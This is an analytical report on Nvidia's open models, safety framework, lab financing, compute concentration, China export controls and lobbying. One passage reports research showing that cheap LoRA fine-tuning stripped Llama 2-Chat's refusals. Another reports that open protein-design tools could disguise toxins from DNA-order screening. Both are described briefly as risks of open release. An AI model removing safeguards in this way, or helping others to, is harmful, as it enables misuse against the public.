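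Huawei published the weights of two smaller Pangu models in June 2025, under a licence that forbids their use in the European Union. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI argued that one of them, Pangu Pro MoE, was suspiciously similar to an Alibaba model. Huawei denied building on another company's model.

Nvidia wants to keep developers who already use its chips, while Huawei has to persuade developers to adopt its less familiar Ascend chips. A model that runs well on Ascend from the start helps Huawei persuade them. But Huawei could gain more by helping DeepSeek use Ascend, because DeepSeek's models are much more popular than Huawei's own Pangu models.

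### Safety testing

Nvidia joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and published its frontier safety framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, in 2025. Staff give each model a risk score from 1 to 5 based on its abilities, its intended use and how independently it can act. The riskiest models need a detailed assessment and approval from the head of the business unit. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation, but it gives few measurable test results that would stop a release.

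Several of Nvidia's safeguards suit a hosted service better than an open model. The company says it can limit access to a misused model or roll it back to an earlier version, but it cannot do either to copies that people have already downloaded.

Rules based on training computation may not cover Nvidia's models either. Nemotron 3 Super took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25, and California's frontier AI law applies above 10^26. A model with four times as many active parameters would still fall below both thresholds if Nvidia trained it on the same amount of data.

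Much of Nvidia's other safety work consists of tools for customers. Its open-source program garak sends a model thousands of known attacks and records which ones succeed. NemoClaw adds privacy and security controls to AI agents, according to VentureBeat (2026). The new Model Risk Bench, which Nvidia developed with Microsoft and others, helps companies check models for problems such as weak cybersecurity, privacy leaks and bias, as Hintze reported. These tools can help a bank choose a model, but they leave much of the testing to the buyer and do little to show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

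In 2025 Amazon tested whether its Nova Premier model could help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to release. Customers use Nova through Amazon's cloud, so Amazon could still restrict it later. Nvidia, by contrast, publishes weights that it can't recall. This is a reason to test more before release, though Nvidia's models have also been less capable than the best closed ones.

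### Does open release spread capability or risk?

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI lab, and a company in a small language market can adapt an open model without paying to train one from scratch. Safety researchers also need the weights, because they can't examine a model's internal workings through a chat window. When Huang announced the Hugging Face deal, he argued that open weights also prevent a few companies from controlling AI.

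The main argument against open release is that users can remove a model's safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used a single GPU to make Meta's model comply with nearly all the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. An earlier Nvidia licence ended a user's rights if they disabled a safeguard without a suitable replacement, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack.

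Developers may be able to make some dangerous abilities harder to restore by filtering training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, though they could still use such information when a user supplied it. Nvidia could adopt this method, and outsiders could partly check its work because Nvidia publishes much of its data.

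*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. By this standard, a Nemotron model that is weaker than a free Chinese one adds little risk. The argument is less convincing if Nemotron 4 turns out to be the best open model. It is also less convincing for training data and methods, which help other developers build stronger models later, including developers that do no safety testing.

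Specialised models need to be judged separately. In October Nvidia and the University of Washington's Baker Lab released RFD4-Proteina, which designs proteins about 13 times as fast as an earlier model in one benchmark. Such models help researchers find drugs, but Wittmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Science* that open protein-design tools could also disguise known toxins from the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They worked with suppliers to fix most of the weakness before publishing. Developers of new design tools could likewise let suppliers test their screening against the tools before release.

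## Effects on the pace and concentration of frontier AI

Nvidia's investments and guarantees can increase the total amount of AI computing, but while chips are scarce, they mostly change who gets it. Without this support, frontier AI as a whole would probably be delayed by only a few weeks, but a single lab that lost half its computing could fall more than four months behind its rivals within a year.

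### What would happen without Nvidia's money

Suppose a lab wants a gigawatt of Nvidia equipment but can't lease a data centre without a guarantee, which Nvidia refuses to give. The lab cancels its order, and Nvidia sells the chips to another customer that was waiting for them. The world has as much computing power as if the lab had bought them. If the other customer is a cloud company, it may rent the chips to the same lab.

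Withdrawing its financial backing from AI labs would reduce Nvidia's sales only if the cancelled orders exceeded those it could not have filled anyway. If fiscal 2027 sales are set at 100, Nvidia expects to supply 175 in fiscal 2028, while customers' August forecasts totalled about 200. Labs that need its backing should buy about a quarter of that supply, or 44. If half of those purchases depend on the backing, withdrawing it would reduce demand by 22 to about 178, and Nvidia would still sell everything it could make.

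The table repeats the calculation for other shares. The labs' purchases come to about $180 billion. The last column assumes that customers' forecasts are 10% too high, as may happen during a shortage.

| Purchases that would have happened anyway | Purchases that depend on the backing | As a share of Nvidia's sales | Fall in Nvidia's sales without the backing | Fall if forecasts are 10% too high |
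|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $144 billion | 20% | 6% | 16% |
| 50% | $90 billion | 12.5% | None | 9% |
| 80% | $36 billion | 5% | None | 1% |

If the forecasts are right, Nvidia's sales fall only if less than 43% of the purchases would have happened anyway. The earlier guess for the Ohio site, that a fifth to a half of its sales are extra, corresponds to the lower two rows, where Nvidia's backing adds 0% to 9% to the company's sales in fiscal 2028. The backing adds less to the world's supply of accelerators, because without it Google and AMD could use some of the memory and packaging that Nvidia no longer needed.

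Over several years, the backing can also lead the industry to make more chips. A guarantee makes a lab's future orders more certain, so Nvidia can promise to buy more memory and manufacturing capacity. Its suppliers then build more factories, which start production two or three years later. The effect disappears if the suppliers were already building as fast as they could, or if hyperscalers' orders alone would have persuaded them to expand. Nvidia told investors in August that the five largest hyperscalers would probably spend $1.3 trillion on capital investments in 2027, up from nearly $800 billion in 2026.

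The hyperscalers may not be able to sustain this spending from their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate that their capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If lenders became reluctant to lend, the queue for chips could shrink quickly, and a supplier's guarantee would do more to keep total purchases up.

AI computing capacity is growing so fast that even a noticeable increase in supply brings future capacity forward only slightly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if Nvidia's backing eventually made the total 10% larger, the world would reach any given capacity about a month earlier.

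So far, the growth of computing capacity has not obviously sped up as Nvidia's shareholdings have increased. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over the same period, Nvidia's shareholdings rose from a few billion dollars to about $100 billion. This evidence is weak, because growth might have slowed even more without that money, but it doesn't suggest a large effect.

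### How much progress comes from computing

To turn chips into an effect on AI, one needs to know how much better a model gets with more computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On this scale, GPT-5 is about half a unit above GPT-4.5. The paper then models capability as

C = k ln F + b,

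where F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra training helps, and b measures the quality of the methods, including the data. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Within each family, Meta used the same methods for models of different sizes, so the differences between them come mainly from computing.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 of this to better methods, which reduced the computing needed for a given capability roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would add about 0.27 units a year (0.168 × ln 5). Methods and computing would then each account for about half of the progress.

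Methods' share of the progress is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that methods reduced the computing needed by anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama family they used. With computing held fixed, capability rose by 0.1 to 0.5 units, so methods could account for between a fifth and nine-tenths of the progress.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. Anthropic's figures support this, as most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reported Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed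 out that the largest models could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models.

If outsiders have overestimated how fast training runs grew, they have credited too little of the progress to better methods. For example, if frontier developers only doubled their training computation each year, rather than increasing it fivefold, computation would explain 0.12 units of the yearly gain and methods the other 0.43. The computation needed for a given capability would then have fallen thirteenfold a year.

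The timing of recent progress also points to methods as a cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and came after growth in chip supply had slowed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that since February 2026, a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen material from the company's codebase has fallen about seven times faster than before. OpenAI may have devoted much more computing to pretraining, but steady growth in chips can't easily explain such a large and sudden change.

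With the average k, a 10% cut in training computation lowers capability by 0.018 units, or about twelve days of progress at the frontier. Halving training computation lowers capability by the equivalent of two and a half months of progress.

### Better methods also take chips

These figures leave out the computing that researchers use to find better methods. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Even at a sixth of their peak speed, these chips could do 10^26 operations in about three days. A lab therefore uses most of its computing for work other than final training runs, such as serving customers, producing training data and testing ideas. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found the same pattern in figures that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed their shares.

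Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

AI research needs both ideas and chips to test them. With the same labour, a 10% cut in research computing slows progress in methods by about 5%. This slowdown and the direct loss from smaller training runs would together put frontier AI about three weeks behind after a year of a 10% cut. If the cut lasted three years, the gap would grow to five or six weeks.

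The exponents are assumptions, and people disagree about the size of computing's contribution. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because Anthropic increased its research computing at the same time. Outsiders can't easily settle this because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

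Some methods also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for the mixture-of-experts design. In the example, the design saves 10% of the computing in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab with few chips could know about such a method but gain little from it.

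This may help explain why experiments with small models find slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on public data using the published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26. The experiments also left out everything labs keep secret and any gains from reinforcement learning.

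Kaplan's view that methods have dominated is compatible with his description of computing as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because a lab's chips can matter a great deal even if its final training runs are small.

### Better chips

Nvidia can also speed up AI by improving its chips, which affects the pace more than its financing does. Computation per dollar improved by about 60% a year between its 2016 flagship and the H100 of 2022.

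Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin cuts the cost of each token by a factor of 35, in addition to the 30-fold gain per megawatt. Both figures cover inference, where faster memory and links between chips help most. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, more cautiously puts the improvement per watt between generations at three to five times, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

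The full cost of a gigawatt rises from about $45 billion with Blackwell to $60 billion with Vera Rubin. If Vera Rubin does four times as much work per watt, each dollar buys three times as much computing.

A lab that replaced all of its Blackwell chips without using more electricity could train with four times as many operations. That equals about five months of frontier progress in the model of Ho and colleagues. The backing for labs adds a few weeks at most. Nvidia's competitors also improve their chips quickly, so part of the five-month gain would have happened without Nvidia.

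### Who has the computing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so ownership figures don't show who uses the computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, or a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or computing rented abroad.

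Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal companies score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Squaring gives the largest companies the most weight. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. For ownership of AI computing, the five hyperscalers' shares contribute about 1,240 to the index, and the many smaller owners add a little more.

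Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five AI labs use. Together they used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s in December 2025, roughly 30% of the world's total. The table shows each lab's share of those 6.1 million, and what the shares would be if another 3 million were divided equally, either between OpenAI and Anthropic or among five new labs.

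| | December 2025 | 3 million more for OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 million more for five new labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 35.5% | 19.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| Meta | 16.3% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 10.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Each new lab | – | – | 6.6% |
| Herfindahl index | 2,220 | 2,600 | 1,220 |

The same 3 million chips could raise the index by about 380 or lower it by 1,000, depending on how the supplier allocates them. A supplier can therefore greatly affect concentration even when it cannot change the total supply of computing.

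The starting value is approximate. If Google DeepMind used 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the top of Epoch AI's range, the index for December 2025 would be about 2,450. The index also covers only five labs, and including Chinese developers and smaller companies would lower it.

A low index does not guarantee competition at the frontier either. Each new lab in the last column has 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the 386,000 OpenAI used at the end of 2024 but only about a third of what OpenAI used a year later. All five of these labs might be able to build good models without any of them catching up.

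Concentration among labs has probably risen since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Parekh, citing The Information, put OpenAI's commitments for future computing at $750 billion in September.

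Dylan Patel predicts that these two labs will control most of the world's available AI computing by 2028. According to 华尔街见闻, he expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with half of the additions going to the two labs by the end of 2027. If the labs started with less than half of the total and took exactly half of everything new, their share would stay below half, even if the new chips were much better. His prediction therefore requires them to take well over half of the additions in 2028.

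### Does Nvidia keep more labs alive?

Nvidia's defenders can argue that its money keeps the frontier open to companies other than the hyperscalers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google, which has its own chips and cash. Without outside credit, they might have to give a cloud company more control in return for data centres, or merge with a richer company as xAI did. The Ohio site also lets OpenAI expand without renting from Microsoft or Amazon.

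But neither lab owes its survival to Nvidia. OpenAI's computing grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and most of that growth came before Nvidia's largest investment. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so Nvidia's $30 billion would pay for about seven months of it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SoftBank were also willing to fund one or both labs. Nvidia has probably helped the two grow faster and on better terms.

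The opposing argument is that Nvidia strengthens companies already ahead. Its biggest guarantee went to OpenAI, the largest user of computing among the five labs. A new competitor that borrows without a guarantee pays more for the same building, and because chips are scarce, those for Ohio may come out of another customer's allocation. If a competitor lost half of its computing as a result, then by the figures used above it would lose 0.12 units of capability from smaller training runs and 0.08 in the first year from slower research. The total, 0.20 units, is more than four months of frontier progress and about as large as the gap that Ho and colleagues found between the best model and the tenth best in late 2025.

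Better methods partly make up for a shortage of chips. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a lab with a sixth of the leader's computing can match the leader's current models within a year, but only if it learns the new methods. Labs try to keep those methods secret. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The better labs keep their secrets, the more a newcomer needs chips to run its own experiments.

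Both arguments are partly right because they concern different competitors. Nvidia's support strengthens OpenAI and Anthropic relative to both Google and start-ups. The effect relative to start-ups is probably larger, since both labs had other ways to raise money and most start-ups do not. Nvidia's investments in Mistral and other small labs help them compete, but are small compared with its support for the leaders. If the labs it backs outside the top five were still releasing models within six months of the frontier in 2028, that would be good evidence that its money had kept more labs competitive.

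### What competition authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped Nvidia from buying Arm, which licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry. It sued to block the purchase in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken its rivals, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

The FTC also studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Its January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for labs to switch clouds, limit other developers' access to computing and talent, and give the cloud companies sensitive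 information about the labs. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The report did not cover Nvidia's investments, but in some of Nvidia's deals, labs likewise spend the investor's money on the investor's products.

The US Justice Department is handling the inquiry into Nvidia. In September 2024, Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena from the department, contrary to press reports. The investigation was still open in October 2026, when the department was also reviewing the purchase of Hugging Face. US merger law can apply to a minority stake that may substantially lessen competition, but it exempts shares bought solely as an investment. Side agreements about chips or exclusive sites would therefore matter more in such a case than the size of Nvidia's stake.

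European authorities have found it harder to review partnerships in which nobody gains control. Britain's competition authority looked at the same three partnerships as the FTC and decided between September 2024 and March 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation.

The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software for sharing GPUs among many jobs, in December 2024. It found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs, but that customers would still have good alternatives to Run:ai's software. Commission officials had separately asked other companies whether Nvidia tied GPU sales to other products, but they had not opened a formal case by late 2025.

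France's competition authority searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In June 2024 it published an opinion on generative AI that raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Reuters reported the next month that the authority was preparing charges, but it had announced none by late 2025.

China's case concerns promises that Nvidia made in 2020 to win approval for buying Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Nvidia had agreed to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not to force them to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's products together. The Chinese market regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after the US tightened its export controls. In September 2025, during trade talks with the US, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. In November 2025 the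 White House said that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade deal, which suggests that the case served at least partly as a bargaining tool.

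## Sales to China and lobbying over AI rules

China used to provide a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data centre revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, sales to China of the H200, the best chip Nvidia could legally sell there, made up less than 1%. US export limits caused much of the fall, but the Chinese government now also discourages purchases. Nvidia has lobbied against the limits, and its opponents on this issue include a lab that it supplies and partly owns.

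### From the A100 to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The limits covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on two of its products and kept selling them as the A800 and H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later by restricting chips on arithmetic performance alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does about a seventh as much arithmetic as the H100 but has faster memory, making it poor for training but good for inference.

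In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use, according to Game Industry Library (2025). The administration changed its mind in July, and in August the president confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, as Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported. By late October Nvidia had sold about $50 million of H20s under the new licences, so the government's share was at most $7.5 million.

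By then China had become the main obstacle. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Later that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials also urged companies in the country not to buy the chip.

### The H200 licences

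In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it now decides case by case for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The H200 scores about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limits to include chips it had already chosen.

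The exporter has to certify that a sale will not delay any order from a US customer or use factory capacity that US customers need. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to US customers. The Chinese buyer has to screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment. The testing rule also lets the Treasury collect revenue from the sales. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips that come from Taiwan for testing are imports, and in January Trump imposed a 25% duty on them.

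Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each. Chinese customs officers at first turned the chips away, and Beijing then reportedly approved purchases of about 400,000. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. At the reported price, those chips would have cost $1.1 billion, less than Nvidia earns in a day. Nvidia again assumes no revenue from data centre computing products in China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer.

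### Chips that China rents

Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing. Renting was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. In May, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too, as they have since 2023.

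Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Computing counts as significant if the chips serving such customers, at one site or several linked ones, have a combined total processing performance above 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, while a frontier training run takes tens of thousands. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence.

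The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying US company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold in these countries would end up elsewhere. As Nvidia had asked, the rule formally repeals most of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up a licensing system for chips in most of the world. The administration had already stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025 after industry and allied governments protested.

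BIS (2026) made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Four days earlier, Huang had resigned over a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer under US investigation for possible diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. The *Wall Street Journal* called the rule a sign that the affair was influencing policy, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). If so, much of Nvidia's influence in Washington had depended on Huang. The day after the rule became public, Nvidia's board set up a committee of independent directors and outside advisers to oversee national security and export controls, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

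### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who use American chips write their software for CUDA, which keeps them as customers and helps American technology remain the world's standard. Nvidia says a ban gives Huawei a protected market of about $50 billion a year. Under that argument, Huawei can spend the profits on better chips, Chinese engineers fix the faults in its software because they have no alternative, and Huawei eventually sells the result abroad. In May 2025, Huang called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

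The counterargument is that Chinese labs have good engineers, electricity and money, and that chips are what they lack most. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller amount of training computation. A month later Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing, while American labs could devote huge amounts to research.

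The two sides partly disagree about timing. Suppose Chinese buyers want 100 units of computing and Huawei can make 20. If the United States allows Nvidia to sell 40, Huawei still sells all 20 of its units, and China has 60 instead of 20. Nvidia's sales take no revenue from Huawei until the two companies can together supply more than 100 units. Before then, those sales can hold Huawei back only through software, because engineers who have both kinds of chip will probably write for Nvidia's first. Nvidia's argument therefore gets stronger as Huawei's output grows.

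Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so 2 million H200s would have tripled that capacity. If training runs also tripled in size, the formula of Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 0.18 units of capability, or four months of progress at the frontier. By the same formula, the 40,000 chips that actually arrived would add less than a week of progress.

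### What Huawei can make

The table uses the manufacturers' specifications to compare the chips on the two measures in the January rule. The Ascend 910C was Huawei's main AI chip in 2025. That September, the company announced the 950DT, planned for release at the end of 2026.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
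| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| *January 2026 limit* | *21,000* | *6.5* |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 |

Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, scores lower than its older 910C. The 950DT handles the short number formats that modern models use, which the 910C does not, but its lower score still suggests that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, is struggling. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Many 910Cs contain circuits that TSMC made for a company acting as a front for Huawei, before TSMC discovered the arrangement in 2024. High-bandwidth memory is another limit because the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, though Huawei says it now has its own.

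Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but some analysts thought it could make several times as many. Bloomberg reported in September that the company planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026. Those would equal roughly 450,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the TPU capacity that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei was producing about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia and that the figure would fall to 2% by 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster.

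Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and outperforms Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack by about 70%, but SemiAnalysis calculated that it uses nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so it is limited more by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) found that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

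The evidence on quality is more favorable to Huawei. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial part of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek also published the software it uses for this, which makes the chips easier for other companies to use. A year earlier it had reportedly failed to train a model on Ascend chips. Nvidia can fairly say that this is the loss of dependence it warned about. But China's drive for its own chips began well before 2022, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018. The controls probably sped up a shift that Beijing already wanted.

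On present evidence, the case for withholding chips is stronger than the case for selling them for the next two or three years. Huawei cannot come close to meeting Chinese demand, so American chips would mostly add to China's total supply. Nvidia's argument would deserve more weight if Huawei began to accumulate unsold chips or win large orders outside China.

### Huawei and the Chinese state

Huawei is formally owned by its employees, but the state shapes its market. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. Based on the CloudMatrix figures, Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's. At half price, that electricity would cost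 only about 15% more than Nvidia's at full price.

Huawei's customers give it different incentives from Nvidia's. It has little need to buy shares in labs or guarantee their rent, since the government already gives them a reason to buy Ascend chips. It gains from US export controls, which weaken its strongest competitor. It would also suffer less from a fall in private demand for AI if state-funded orders continued. But it has less freedom to choose customers for profit, and officials can ask it to favour a national project over a lab that would pay more. Protection from competition may also make Huawei slower to fix faults in its products, although DeepSeek and other demanding customers press it to fix them.

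China's policy of turning away H200s slows progress at its own labs. Huawei can presumably sell every chip it makes, so the policy brings it few extra sales today. Beijing may value independence more than a few months of AI progress. It may also have expected the labs to keep renting Nvidia's chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, in which case the November rule has made the policy much more harmful to them.

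### Lobbying and the GAIN AI Act

Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and about $5 million in 2025. That is much less than Meta's $26 million, and Huang's meetings with Trump probably achieved more than the lobbying. The administration dropped the worldwide licensing plan in May 2025, allowed H20 sales to China again in July, soon after one of those meetings, and allowed H200 sales in December. But Trump declined to let Nvidia sell even a reduced version of Blackwell there.

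The GAIN AI Act would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to US buyers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. Republican senator Jim Banks proposed it with Democrat Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill addressed "a problem that does not exist". This argument was already weak, and Nvidia has contradicted it since August 2026 by forecasting that it can meet about 85% of demand, which means that any modern chip it sends to China makes another customer wait.

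Anthropic backed the bill, as did Amazon and Microsoft, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. All three buy or rent large numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have moved ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue. Amazon rents out its own accelerators through its cloud, so the bill would have cost it very little. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill in December 2025, days after Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington. Part of the idea survived a month later, when BIS required exporters of H200s to certify that US customers would not have to wait.

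Other bills went further. The SAFE Chips Act, which a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced that December, would stop the government from licensing stronger chips for China for 30 months. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual chip sales, much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite a sudden campaign against it by conservative commentators on social media. The full House passed the Remote Access Security Act the same month, to give BIS clearer authority over rented chips. Votes like these suggest that Nvidia has had much more success with the White House than with Congress. (The Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of chips after sale, belongs to the next section.)

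### Safety law and warnings of catastrophe

Nvidia also opposes state laws on AI. In December 2025 Huang said that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry and endanger national security, and he called for a single federal standard. The following week Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Huang dismisses warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he said that "doomer" stories had done a lot of damage by frightening people away from investing in AI, including in making it safer. He added that companies asking governments for more regulation had a conflict of interest. This has some merit, because an established lab can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up. But Huang has a conflict of interest too, since nearly all of Nvidia's revenue depends on the growth of AI.

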